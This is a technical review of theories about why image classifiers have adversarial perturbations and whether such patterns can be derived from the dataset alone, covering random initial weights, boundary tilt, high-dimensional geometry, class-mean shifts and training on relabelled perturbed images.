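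Allen-Zhu and Li also explain robust networks differently from Gorton and Lewis. In their theory, adversarial training keeps the features and removes the dense mixtures, which changes the weights only slightly. They report that adversarial training raised the accuracy under attack of a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10 from 0% to over 42%, while most of its neurons kept roughly the same weights. The perturbations also began to look more like parts of actual images, as their theory predicts.

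The theory covers two-layer networks trained on data that follows the sparse model, and Allen-Zhu and Li note that photographs have much richer structure. They add that for some other data, such as well-behaved mixtures of Gaussians, ordinary training already finds the most robust classifier. Dense mixtures of features do not explain the fragile networks that Richardson and Weiss trained on two noisy faces, because those images contained no sparse features to mix.

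## The view that the pattern belongs to the individual model or to high-dimensional space

A network starts training from random weights and may retain traces of them. Its perturbations would then contain structure that comes from the random seed and could not be derived from the dataset. Other researchers attribute adversarial examples to the number of dimensions in an image, which does not depend on what the image shows.

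### Weights that training never changes

The corner pixels of MNIST digits are always black, so their value is zero. Gradient descent changes the weight between a pixel and a hidden neuron in proportion to the pixel's value, so the weights from corner pixels keep their random starting values. These weights have no effect on ordinary digits, but if an attacker brightens a corner, the network's response depends on these random values.

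Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, extend this from pixels to directions. They assume that the training images vary in only $d-\ell$ of the $d$ dimensions and lie in a flat subspace $P$. Their network computes $\sum_i u_i \max(0, w_i^\top x)$ with $m$ hidden neurons. The output weights $u_i$ stay at $\pm 1/\sqrt m$, and the $w_i$ start as random vectors of length about 1. One step of gradient descent changes $w_i$ by

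$$\Delta w_i = \eta\, u_i \sum_j g_j\, y_j\, s_{ij}\, x_j,$$

where $g_j > 0$ is larger for images the network still classifies poorly, and $s_{ij}$ is 1 if neuron $i$ is active on image $j$ and 0 otherwise. The right-hand side is a sum of training images, so it lies in $P$. The part of $w_i$ perpendicular to $P$, written $\hat w_i$, never changes.

The clean images have no component along $\hat w_i$, so these leftover components do not affect accuracy on them, but they do affect the input gradient. The part of the gradient outside $P$ is the sum of $u_i \hat w_i$ over the active neurons. With $k$ active neurons, the length of this part is about $\sqrt{k\ell/(md)}$, and Melamed and colleagues prove that it is almost always at least $\sqrt{k\ell/(2md)}$. If half the neurons are active and nearly all directions are flat, this lower bound is about 0.5, regardless of how many images the network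 trained on.

They also construct a universal perturbation from the leftovers:

$$z \propto y_0 \Big(\sum_{u_i<0} \hat w_i - \sum_{u_i>0} \hat w_i\Big),$$

where $y_0$ is the network's current answer. Every image of one class gets the same pattern, so someone who attacked a single network would find a class-specific pattern, although it consists entirely of random starting weights. Another seed would give a nearly perpendicular one, because two independent random vectors in 2,856 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. A pattern that recurs across images therefore need not come from the dataset. It has to recur across seeds as well.

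The theorem's constants make it weak at realistic sizes. It requires $\ell \ge 32(m-1)\log(m^2 d)$, which for the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10 allows at most eight hidden neurons. Its bound on the length of $z$ can also exceed the length of the image. Melamed and colleagues therefore ran experiments with a three-layer network, on MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions and on random points from a sphere of 28 dimensions. Dividing the first layer's starting weights by a constant made the network harder to fool with perturbations outside the data subspace and with unrestricted ones. It had almost no effect on the network's robustness to perturbations inside the subspace, which do not depend on the leftover starting weights.

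A weight penalty has a similar effect, because each training step multiplies $\hat w_i$ by $1-\eta\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. In their analysis, shrinking the leftovers by a factor of $\sqrt{2d}$ is enough to make the length of perturbations outside $P$ equal to that of the image. For CIFAR-10, this factor is about 78. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a penalty of 0.0005, both common settings, that takes about 87,000 steps, or roughly 220 passes through the data in batches of 128. Ordinary training can thus erase much of the random start or leave much of it in place, depending on the training settings.

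Real photographs do not lie exactly in a subspace. In CIFAR-10, 216 directions account for 95% of the variance, and the other 2,856 account for the remaining 5%. Training still changes the weights along those 2,856 directions, but slowly. Convolution weakens the argument further. A filter that covers 3 by 3 pixels in three color channels has 27 weights and is applied to patches from the whole image. These patches vary to some extent in all 27 dimensions, so none of the filter's weights stays at its starting value for lack of data.

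### Networks without any training

A network can have adversarial perturbations before training begins. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, study

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt k}\sum_{\ell=1}^k a_\ell\, \psi(w_\ell^\top x),$$

where $\psi$ is the neurons' nonlinearity, each $a_\ell$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random, and the $w_\ell$ are random vectors of length about 1. For ReLU neurons and an input of length $\sqrt d$, the mean square of the output is about $\tfrac12$, and so is the squared length of the input gradient. If the function is close to linear, the distance to the point where the output changes sign is the output divided by the gradient's length, typically about 1. A CIFAR-10 image on this scale has length 55. Bubeck and colleagues prove that the gradient hardly changes within distances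 much shorter than $\sqrt d$, so a single step along it is enough. They add that for ReLU neurons a step along $\sum_\ell a_\ell w_\ell$ would also work. That direction is the same for every input, and it has the same form as the universal perturbation of Melamed and colleagues.

Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, had already proved a similar result for random networks of any fixed depth in which each layer is much smaller than the one before it. The result holds for any distribution of inputs, including distributions that some other classifier could handle robustly. They also trained networks with two to eight layers to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones, with images scaled to a length of 28. For most images, they found adversarial perturbations only a few units long.

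These proofs establish vulnerability without using data, so they cannot explain class-specific structure. The sign of a random network's output does not correspond to a class such as frog or truck. Redrawing the weights changes the direction of the perturbation for the same image, and apart from any component along the image itself, all directions are equally likely. The average over seeds therefore contains no pattern related to either class. The result applies to a trained network only to the extent that training preserves the random initial weights, as it does in the lazy regime and in the flat directions that Melamed and colleagues describe.

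### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin proposed a different mechanism, which needs no randomness. A linear classifier can put a large weight on a direction in which the images hardly vary, and almost all its answers stay the same. Geometrically, its boundary tilts until it lies close to the images. Suppose the data are normally distributed and centred on the boundary, with variance $v_\perp$ in the direction the classifier originally used and $v_z$ in the low-variance direction. Tilting by an angle $\theta$ then changes the answer on a share of images equal to

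$$\frac1\pi \arctan\!\Big(\sqrt{v_z / v_\perp}\,\tan\theta\Big).$$

With $v_\perp = 1$ and $v_z = 10^{-6}$, a tilt of 81 degrees changes 0.2% of the answers. If the classifier started as the nearest-mean classifier, this tilt brings the boundary about six times closer to the class means. A tilt of 89 degrees changes 1.8% of the answers and brings the boundary 57 times closer.

Tanay and Griffin produced such a tilt with images whose left half was random noise and whose right half was black for one class and white for the other. They replaced 5% of the 10,000 training images with pure noise, which a classifier could sort correctly only by chance. With a suitable weight penalty, a linear support vector machine ended up 3 degrees from the class-mean difference. Without a penalty, it fitted every noise image and ended up 87 degrees away, and its perturbation was faint and looked like noise.

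A support vector machine has no random start, so the same images always give the same noise. The dataset therefore determines this pattern, but only through accidental pixel values in about 500 corrupted images. A new sample drawn the same way would give different noise, and someone who knew only the class means and covariance of the underlying images could not predict the noise.

Tilting and leftover starting weights also act in different directions. On MNIST, the support vector machines never tilted along directions in which the data did not vary at all, because a classifier needs some variation to fit. The networks of Melamed and colleagues keep their random starting weights in those directions. Tanay and Griffin also distinguish tilt that improves accuracy, such as the tilt of $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$ for Gaussian classes, from extra tilt that only fits the training sample.

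*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) builds on this account by conjecturing that adversarial training removes the tilt along low-variance directions. Perturbations would then stay closer to the set of natural images, which could explain why the input gradients of adversarially trained networks look recognisable.

### The geometry of many dimensions

Some theorems leave the network out altogether. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) attributes much of the vulnerability to the number of directions that lead away from the data. A classifier can be right about every image on a low-dimensional surface and wrong about many points just off it. Other proofs rely on concentration of measure, the tendency of volume in high-dimensional spaces to lie close to the boundary of any large region. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role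 of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, restate one such theorem for images whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. For any classifier that assigns less than half of that space to a class, an image of the class is already misclassified or has an adversarial example within L2 distance $\varepsilon$ with probability at least

$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon},$$

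where $U$ is the highest density that the class reaches anywhere.

The theorem is informative only if $U$ is moderate, but real classes fill a tiny part of the space. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume of a box around each class, adding altered copies of the images to have enough to measure. For photographs of vegetable seeds at 32 by 32 pixels, the average volume was about $e^{-0.8 \times 3072}$, which makes $U$ at least $10^{1067}$. At realistic perturbation sizes, the guaranteed probability is then below zero, so the theorem gives no information.

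Attacks nevertheless became easier as the resolution rose. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks on three sets of images, each at four resolutions. For an adversarially trained EfficientNet on the seed photographs, the mean squared change per pixel value that fooled the network on 90% of the images fell from 0.00067 at 64 by 64 pixels to 0.000022 at 400 by 400. The L2 length of the perturbation stayed about the same, at 2.9 and 3.2, while that of the images grew about sixfold, much as in the random networks. The extra change needed to reach a chosen wrong class was small and shrank with resolution. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether geometry is responsible for the trend, because the architecture could also cause it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, concludes that geometry alone is unlikely to explain adversarial examples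 on real images.

An attacker can also fool a network on the same image with many different perturbations. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, searched around 100 CIFAR-10 test images for the shortest perturbation that changed the network's answer, then for the shortest one perpendicular to it, and so on up to 50. In an ordinarily trained network, all 50 were hard to notice. The decision boundary mostly stayed close between these directions too, which contradicts an early suggestion that adversarial examples sit in isolated pockets. As with the PGD runs of Mądry and colleagues, there is no single perturbation to derive.

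### The size of a class as the network sorts it

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured the whole region of image space that a network confidently assigns to a class. They call it the perceptual manifold and define it as all images to which the network gives the class a probability above 0.9. To draw a sample, they start from uniform random noise and follow the gradient of the class's log-probability until the probability passes 0.9. They then compute the participation ratio of the samples,

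$$d_{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance along the $j$-th independent direction. It is 1 if the samples vary in one direction only and 3,072 if they vary equally in all directions of a CIFAR-10 image.

For a standard network with 94.8% accuracy on clean images and 0% under attack, the region had about 3,060 dimensions. Natural images of a class had about 10, or about 20 by a second method based on the distances between neighbouring samples. The gap was larger on ImageNet, where the region for a ResNet-50 had over 130,000 of 150,528 possible dimensions and the photographs had about 20. For CLIP, the region for a prompt of meaningless letters had about as many dimensions as the region for "a photo of a bedroom".

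Salvatore and colleagues argue that a region with so many dimensions must come close to every image. They model it as an ellipsoid with $d$ dimensions at a random place in a space of $D$ dimensions. Two random points differ by a mean square of 1/6 per pixel value. The ellipsoid can make up the difference along its own directions but not along the others, so the expected squared distance from a random image is

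$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\Big(0,\ \sqrt{d/6} - R\Big)^2,$$

where $R$ is the ellipsoid's effective radius. With radii chosen to match the estimated volume of the real region, this falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for one that fills the space. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7. A perturbation with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 has an L2 length of at most 1.7, so the model explains why the region is nearer than another random image but not why such small perturbations reach it.

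They tested two predictions on 18 networks that covered a wide range of robustness. As robustness increased, the regions had fewer dimensions, down to about 250 for the best networks, and the squared distance from random noise to the region rose from near zero to about 600. Samples from the regions mostly looked like noise, but some from the lowest-dimensional classes of the most robust networks were recognisable horses, dogs or deer.

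These two findings are less independent than they seem, because the sampling method makes the dimension in large part another measurement of distance. Salvatore and colleagues used a million samples, and a million samples of pure uniform noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063. The samples from the standard network are therefore nearly indistinguishable from the noise they started as, because a tiny step was enough to reach 0.9. A more robust network forces a longer path, which moves the samples away from the noise and lowers the ratio. *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (2022) instead looked for confidently classified points in random flat slices of image space and came to the opposite conclusion, that better and more robust models have regions of higher dimension.

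Salvatore and colleagues also compared the main directions of these regions with those of natural images. For standard networks, the match was no better than chance. This is weak evidence that the dataset leaves no trace in the region, because a cloud of samples that varies equally in all directions has no main directions to compare.

### Existence and direction

The dimension of a region cannot show where the pattern comes from, as a linear classifier illustrates. The images it assigns to one class fill half of the space, so the region has all 3,072 dimensions whatever the weights are. But the shortest perturbation that changes the class is always parallel to the weight vector, which for Gaussian classes is determined by the means and covariance. The pattern depends on which perturbation an attack picks, not on whether a successful one exists near every image. The same distinction appears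 in the theorems of Vardi and colleagues and of Allen-Zhu and Li, where the learning rule makes the network fragile and the data determine the direction of the perturbation.

Trained networks also greatly narrow the choice of perturbation direction. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) uses the trained weights to compute a small subspace for each image in which perturbations should lie. Removing that subspace from the perturbations cut the attack's success rate from 28.0% to 9.2%, while removing a random subspace of the same size cut it only to 25.4%. The images also influence which wrong classes are nearby. Paiton and colleagues found that the wrong classes around an image were less varied in ordinary networks than in adversarially trained ones for eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and that they followed similarity of meaning more closely.

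The random start adds a part of the pattern that would differ after retraining. If this part is large, many perturbations would be adversarial bugs, which change no feature that predicts the class across the dataset. Tsilivis and Kempe found close agreement between seeds on MNIST, but this does not rule out a large contribution from the random start, because they subtracted each network's initial output, which removed most of what the random start would have contributed in flat directions.

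Without that subtraction, the agreement between seeds is a direct measure. Suppose that the input gradient is the sum of a shared part of length $s$, which the data, architecture and learning rule determine, and a random part of length $r$ that is independent for each seed. The cosine similarity between the gradients of two networks on the same image is then about

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2 + r^2}.$$

A similarity of 0.1 would mean that nine-tenths of the gradient's squared length is specific to the model. The shared part could still be recovered by averaging gradients over seeds, because the model-specific parts mostly cancel. The average gradient of 100 such networks would have a cosine similarity of about 0.96 with the shared part.

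## Perturbations built from the dataset alone, and how to score them

All four views fit the fact that a small, noise-like change fools an ordinary network. They differ on what should happen when someone builds a perturbation without a network, or changes the images, the architecture or the seed. The table shows what each view implies if it is the whole explanation, though few of the researchers behind these views claim that it is.

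| | Features of the data | Data with architecture and training rule | Superposition | Individual model or high-dimensional space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a perturbation built without a model work? | Yes, from the right statistics | Yes, given the architecture and training rule | Only if the data fix how features overlap | No better than a random one |
| Can a new model learn the classes from perturbations? | Yes | Yes | Only if its features overlap in a similar way | No |
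| Do the patterns resemble classes? | Only where the class signal is robust | Depends on architecture and training | Rarely, since they mix many features | No |
| Do they follow changes in the dataset? | Yes | Yes, for a fixed architecture | When correlations between features change | No more than they follow a new seed |
| Do they transfer? | Yes, even between architectures | Mostly within one architecture | Between networks with similar overlaps | Rarely |

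The top row is the most direct test of a dataset-only derivation and requires the fewest resources, since it needs only labelled images, a formula and a network to test the result on. Interpreting the result takes more care, because a pattern can fool a network without having much in common with the perturbations that attacks produce.

### Cosine similarity and success rate

Cosine similarity compares the pixels directly. For a derived pattern $p$ and a measured perturbation $g$, it is

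$$\cos(p,g) = \frac{p^\top g}{\|p\|_2\,\|g\|_2}.$$

Two random patterns of 3,072 values typically score about 0.018 above or below zero, so a score of 0.1 on CIFAR-10 is far from chance. When both patterns use the full L-infinity budget at every pixel value, a score of 0.1 means their signs agree on 55% of the values.

The success rate is the share of images on which the pattern changes the network's answer, at a stated norm and budget. The two scores are connected. If the loss is close to linear around an image and $g$ is the input gradient, an L2 step of length $\varepsilon$ along $p$ raises the loss by $\varepsilon\,\|g\|_2\cos(p,g)$. To raise the loss by the same amount as a step along the gradient, a pattern with a cosine of 0.5 has to be twice as long, and a random pattern about 55 times as long.

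A high success rate does not identify the pattern, though, because two perpendicular patterns could each fool a network almost every time. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, prove that at most $1/\alpha^2$ mutually perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of $\alpha$ with the gradient. For example, four directions can have a cosine of 0.5, or a hundred can have a cosine of 0.1. They used this result to construct perpendicular perturbations of L2 length 5 for a fully connected network trained on MNIST. On average, 44 of them fooled the network on a given digit, and about 25 of those also fooled a deeper network. For a pair of convolutional networks, the numbers were 15 and 2.

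### The ceiling set by the random seed

If perturbations from two seeds each consist of a shared component plus an independent seed-specific remainder, their cosine $q$ is about the fraction of each one's squared length that belongs to the shared component. A pattern that matches the shared component perfectly therefore has a cosine of only about $\sqrt{q}$ with either perturbation.

If the two seeds agree with a cosine of 0.2, even a perfect prediction of the shared component scores only $\sqrt{0.2} \approx 0.45$. A derived pattern that scores 0.3 has then done well, because its cosine with the shared component is $0.3/0.45$, or about 0.67. The comparison between seeds is needed to interpret the score, since 0.3 would otherwise look poor.

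Comparing the derived pattern with an average over seeds raises the ceiling, to 0.85 for ten seeds whose perturbations have a pairwise cosine of 0.2. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that, after averaging over models, perturbations made by different attack algorithms for the same ImageNet image had average cosines between 0.43 and 0.64. The comparison covered only the contours of the objects and varied the attack rather than the seed.

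Measurements in *Adversarial Example Decomposition* (2018) allow an estimate of the ceiling on CIFAR-10. He, Lou and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18 networks from different seeds and attacked one of them with ten steps of FGSM. To find the shared component, they attacked the average of the other nine. The first network's perturbation had a length of 0.386 along this shared direction and 1.319 perpendicular to it, so its cosine with the shared direction is 0.28.

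That figure understates the ceiling a little, because the attack on nine networks still contains some of their remainders. If it behaves like an average of nine perturbations, the cosine between two seeds would be about 0.135 and the ceiling about 0.37. He and colleagues trained each network for only ten epochs, so longer training could give a different ceiling.

A perfect prediction of the shared component could have a cosine of only 0.28 with the measured perturbation and still be nearly as good an attack. The likely reason is that an image has many good perturbations, and the cosine compares the prediction with only one of them. The full perturbation changed the first network's answer on 68.3% of images, and the attack computed from the other nine networks did so on 63.7%. On five more ResNet-18 networks that were not used to make the perturbations, the full perturbation changed the answer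 on 46.7% of images and the nine-network attack on 59.5%.

The ceiling for a dataset-only derivation is lower still, because its pattern has to work on every architecture. The fair ceiling therefore comes from pairs of networks that differ in both seed and architecture. He and colleagues estimated the part of the perturbation that architectures share by attacking twelve networks of three architectures, then removed it from the shared perturbation of a fourth. What remained fooled new networks of the fourth architecture on 37–45% of images, and networks of other architectures on 26–30%. A dataset-only derivation would have to reproduce the part that architectures share, which they call "data-dependent" although they computed it by attacking trained networks.

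### Controls

The usual control is to compare a derived pattern with random directions of the same length. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did this for the network CaffeNet with an L2 budget of 2,000, about 4% of the length of an average image on their scale. Their universal perturbation changed the network's prediction on 85% of validation images, compared with 10% for random vectors. They also tested the average of the ImageNet images, a perturbation built from the dataset alone. At a similar length, it fooled the network far less often than the universal perturbation. But this average mixes all 1,000 classes, so the result is weak evidence against derivations that use the labels.

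Random directions are a weak baseline. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues collected the shortest adversarial perturbations for many images and found the 100 main directions in which they varied. A random mixture of those directions fooled the network on 38% of new images. A pattern may therefore beat ordinary random vectors just by overlapping with directions the network is sensitive to, even if it contains no information about a class.

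Drawn shapes are a harder control to beat. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks with Training-free Hybrid Image Transformation*, used a plotting program to draw concentric circles and tiled them in a six-by-six grid. They blurred each photograph to remove its fine detail, added the fine detail of the circles and clipped the result to the perturbation budget. The method uses no model or dataset. With an L-infinity budget of 16 on the 0–255 scale, ten ImageNet networks misclassified 88.67% of images on average. A strong attack that used a trained ResNet-152 as a stand-in for the others reached 88.84%. With a budget of 25.5, the circles reached 98.13%.

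Part of this success comes from blurring away detail that the networks need, and part from adding new detail. An untargeted success rate of almost 90% is no evidence that anyone has derived a pattern from the data. The circles don't target a particular class, so targeted success is the better measure for a class-specific pattern.

To test whether the class information matters, the researcher assigns the labels at random, repeats the derivation and tries the result on a network trained with the true labels. For a class-mean difference on CIFAR-10, this gives the difference between two averages of 5,000 randomly chosen photographs. Its typical size per pixel is $\sqrt{2/5000}$, or 2%, of the standard deviation across images. Scaled up to the full perturbation budget, it is a smooth, photograph-like pattern with no link to either class. If it fools the network as often as the real class-mean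 difference does, the effect comes from the smoothness rather than the class information. The network must still be trained on the true labels, because Vardi and colleagues showed that a network trained on random labels is vulnerable to a sum of its training points weighted by those labels.

The wrong-class control applies the pattern for one class and counts how often the network predicts another. If frog patterns produce "frog" no more often than truck patterns do, the derivation has found a general weakness. *GuidedRay* (2026) reports a related comparison for attackers who see only a network's top prediction and want a particular wrong class. It builds patterns of plus and minus signs from single reference images. On three datasets, with 5,000 correctly classified inputs each, references from the target class led to successful directions more often than random references from other classes.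 This supports the idea that the images carry class-specific directions. But a single photograph also contains a whole object, so the comparison can't show whether faint class statistics or visible shapes explain the result.

### Shifting images along the class-mean difference

Tramèr and colleagues ran the simplest dataset-only attack. For two classes with labels $y = \pm 1$, they computed half the difference between the average images and moved every image towards the other class:

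$$\delta = \tfrac12\big(\mathbb{E}[x \mid y=+1] - \mathbb{E}[x \mid y=-1]\big), \qquad r = -\varepsilon\, y\, \frac{\delta}{\|\delta\|_2}.$$

Here $r$ is the perturbation and $\delta$ is the direction from which it is built. A short calculation for a linear classifier shows why this should work. Averaged over two equally common classes, $y$ times the score is $w^\top\delta$. The perturbation lowers this average by $\varepsilon\, w^\top\delta/\|\delta\|_2$, so the average reaches zero at $\varepsilon = \|\delta\|_2$ for any weights that have a positive cosine with $\delta$, even weights that look like noise.

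This makes the attack general but weakens it as a derivation of adversarial patterns from the dataset. In the two-component example of coarse and fine detail, shifting along the class-mean difference would eventually succeed, but the perturbation would be eight times longer than necessary and almost perpendicular to the shortest one.

For networks, Tramèr and colleagues write the classifier as $f(x) = w^\top\phi(x) + b$, where $\phi$ contains all layers except the last. Let $\delta_\phi$ be half the difference between the class means after the images have passed through $\phi$. Their alignment condition requires the cosine between $w$ and $\delta_\phi$, written $\Delta$, to be positive. In the theorem it has to be well above the classifier's error rate. The shift in the pixels must also move the features in roughly the right direction:

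$$\phi(x+r) - \phi(x) = \alpha\,\delta_\phi + \beta\,\delta_\phi^{\perp}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[-y\alpha] \;\ge\; 1 + \frac{1-\Delta}{\Delta}\,\mathbb{E}|\beta|.$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ measures movement between the class means, and $\beta$ measures sideways movement. If both conditions hold, the shifted images fool the classifier with probability above zero, which is a weak guarantee. For a linear model there is no sideways movement, and the second condition reduces to $\varepsilon \ge \|\delta\|_2$, meaning the image has to move at least half the distance between the class means.

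Tramèr and colleagues tested the attack on 3s and 7s from MNIST with an L2 budget of 4.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on shifted digits | Alignment $\Delta$ | Second condition holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% | 0.55 | Yes |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% | 0.51 | Yes |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% | 0.68 | Yes |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% | 0.79 | No |

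The 0.55 in the top row is the most useful number for judging the derivation. A linear model has no intermediate features, so $\Delta$ is the cosine between the class-mean difference and the direction of the best L2 attack. The dataset-only pattern is therefore about 57 degrees away from the pattern it is supposed to reproduce. The obvious way to try to reduce this angle is to multiply the class-mean difference by the inverse covariance, which for Gaussian classes gives the best classifier's weights. The alignments in the other rows compare directions in feature space, so they can't be used to score a pixel pattern.

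The budget was generous compared with the distances Tramèr and colleagues measured on all ten digits, where a fully connected network's boundary was on average 1.64 away in the direction of the gradient. The boundaries were further away in random directions than towards digits of other classes, so the class-mean direction is better than a random one. But many of the shifted digits show a faint trace of another digit, which an attack on an ordinary network doesn't usually leave.

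In Tramèr and colleagues' tests on other tasks, the linear model again lost more accuracy than the network. For all ten digits, they moved each image by the sign of the difference between two class means, with an L-infinity budget of 0.3. Accuracy fell to 2% for the linear model but only to 66% for the convolutional network. At the same budget, the training-free attack of Tsilivis and Kempe, which also uses the architecture, eventually cut the accuracy of wide fully connected networks to 0%. On DREBIN, a collection of Android apps for training malware detectors, Tramèr and colleagues changed fewer than 10 of 1,000 yes-or-no features per app. Accuracy fell from over 94% to 65% for the linear model and 72% for a network.

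The same shift works against several models partly because their decision boundaries are close together. In the gradient direction, the average gap between the boundaries of two fully connected networks was 0.32, or 0.63 when one of them was adversarially trained. A perturbation of length 4 or 5 goes well past both boundaries. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that the models agree on where the classes lie than that they share fine-grained patterns.

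### A dataset with two different patterns

Tramèr and colleagues also built a dataset on which the class-mean difference is the wrong perturbation for one of two accurate models. They started with 3s and 7s, on which perturbations transferred between a linear and a quadratic model at a rate above 60%. Then they changed two pixels in the centre of every digit so that the pixels have opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s.

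Suppose the pixel values are 1 and −1, and both arrangements in each class are equally common. The 3s then have $(1,-1)$ or $(-1,1)$, and the 7s have $(1,1)$ or $(-1,-1)$. Both pixels average zero in both classes, so the class-mean difference is zero at both pixels, and a linear model gives them no weight. Their product is −1 for every 3 and 1 for every 7. A quadratic model can multiply pixels, so it classifies the digits perfectly from these two pixels alone.

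Both models remained vulnerable, but to different perturbations. Ordinary gradient perturbations fooled only the linear model, and reversing the sign relation at the centre fooled only the quadratic one, so an attacker had to combine the two to fool both.

The class means do not show how the centre pixels differ between classes, but the covariances do, since the two pixels vary in opposite directions among 3s and together among 7s. The dataset contains both patterns, but the images and labels do not determine which one a model will use, since that depends on whether the model can multiply pixels. Even someone who knows the right statistic could not turn it into a fixed perturbation for the class. An attacker can make $(1,-1)$ look like a 7 by raising the second pixel, but has to lower that pixel for $(-1,1)$. These changes cancel when averaged over the 3s, so the perturbation has to be computed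 by applying a formula to each image.

Tramèr and colleagues added the artefact themselves, and they leave open whether any real dataset behaves this way. Their example shows that accurate, fragile models trained on the same images need not share their perturbations.

### Statistical adversaries and the tennis ball

Mandal, Reddy and Malatynski (2026) apply the dataset-only idea to ImageNet in *Statistical Adversaries*. They search the images for patterns strongly linked to particular labels, and use statistical controls to remove links that could have arisen by chance. These controls matter when there are many patterns and 1,000 classes. If a search tested a million pattern-class pairs and accepted any link with a one-in-a-thousand probability of occurring by chance, it would accept about 1,000 meaningless links.

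Mandal and colleagues report that the remaining signals change model predictions directly and predictably, are more targeted than generic image corruptions, and transfer across architectures. They conclude that the dataset's structure, rather than the quirks of a single model, causes some vulnerabilities. This is evidence for the first view on two rows of the table. A pattern can come from the labelled images alone, push predictions towards a particular class and affect more than one architecture.

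A predictable shift in predictions is weaker evidence about the perturbations that attacks find, because the target class may not become the top answer. Moving a class from rank 300 to rank 5 among 1,000 is a large and specific change, but the network's answer stays the same. An attack such as PGD usually makes the target class the top answer within a small perturbation budget. Even if a statistical adversary shifts predictions towards its target more reliably than generic corruptions do, that doesn't settle the main comparison, which is its cosine similarity to the average perturbation towards the same class over many seeds.

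The same distinction is easier to see with a much cruder pattern. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) study attacks in which someone adds a trigger, such as a small red square, to some training images and gives them a chosen label. A network trained on these images gives that label to any image with the trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that ImageNet has such triggers without any tampering. For example, adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make a network answer "tennis ball". They also cite a finding that adding antlers to CIFAR-10 images makes networks more likely to answer "deer".

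Anyone can find the tennis ball by looking at the training images of its class, so this is loosely a dataset-only derivation, and it passes the wrong-class control almost by definition. But a tennis ball is a recognisable object, and the change is small only in the area it covers. If the ball covers 40 by 40 pixels and changes each colour value by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the L2 norm of the change is about 21, whereas Gorton and Lewis used L2 budgets of at most 5 for their adversarially trained ImageNet networks.

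Khaddaj and colleagues define feature strength in a way that could connect the two kinds of pattern. They measure how much a network's output, on images that contain the feature, changes when one more training image contains it. Under this definition, a noise-like signal could depend on the dataset as much as a tennis ball does. Estimating feature strength takes many training runs. For the red square, they trained 100,000 networks on random halves of an altered CIFAR-10. The measure can therefore show that a pattern comes from the data, but it does not derive the pattern.

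## Whether a new model can learn the classes from perturbations alone

Training a new network on perturbations tests whether they contain information about the classes, and it is easier than measuring feature strength. Ilyas and colleagues did this with training sets in which most labels look wrong to a person, because only the perturbation connects the image with its label. If perturbations only exploit accidents in one network's weights, a second network can't learn anything from them that helps it classify ordinary photographs.

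### Two relabelled training sets

For CIFAR-10, the procedure had five steps:

1. Train a ResNet-50 in the ordinary way on the correctly labelled images.
2. Choose a target class $t$ for each training image $x$.
3. Run 100 steps of PGD to find the image within an L2 distance of 0.5 from $x$ that the network classifies as $t$ with the lowest loss.
4. Store this perturbed image with the label $t$ and discard the true label.
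5. Train a new network from random weights on the stored images, then test it on ordinary test images with their true labels.

Ilyas and colleagues chose the targets in two ways. For the random-target set, they drew $t$ at random from the ten classes. Frog photographs then get all ten labels about equally often, so recognising a frog does not help the new network predict the label.

For the fixed-target set, $t$ is always the next class in CIFAR-10's list, so every dog is labelled "frog" and every frog "horse". A network can fit these labels perfectly by recognising the object in each image and giving it the next class's label, but it would then misclassify almost every ordinary photograph. To classify ordinary photographs correctly, a network must have relied on the faint perturbations during training and largely ignored the visible objects. The fixed-target set is therefore the harder test,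 and a network that learned nothing from its perturbations should score close to zero on ordinary photographs, not the 10% of random guessing.

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment in January 2026. The table gives the accuracy on ordinary test images in both studies.

| Training set | CIFAR-10, 2019 | CIFAR-10, 2026 | Restricted ImageNet, 2019 |
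|---|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 94.1% | 96.6% |
| Random targets | 63.3% | 62.0% | 87.9% |
| Fixed targets | 43.7% | 33.4% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet sorts part of ImageNet into nine groups, such as dogs, birds and insects. Because 118 of its 203 underlying classes are dog breeds, a network that always predicted "dog" would be right far more often than one time in nine, so scores on this dataset are less impressive than they look.

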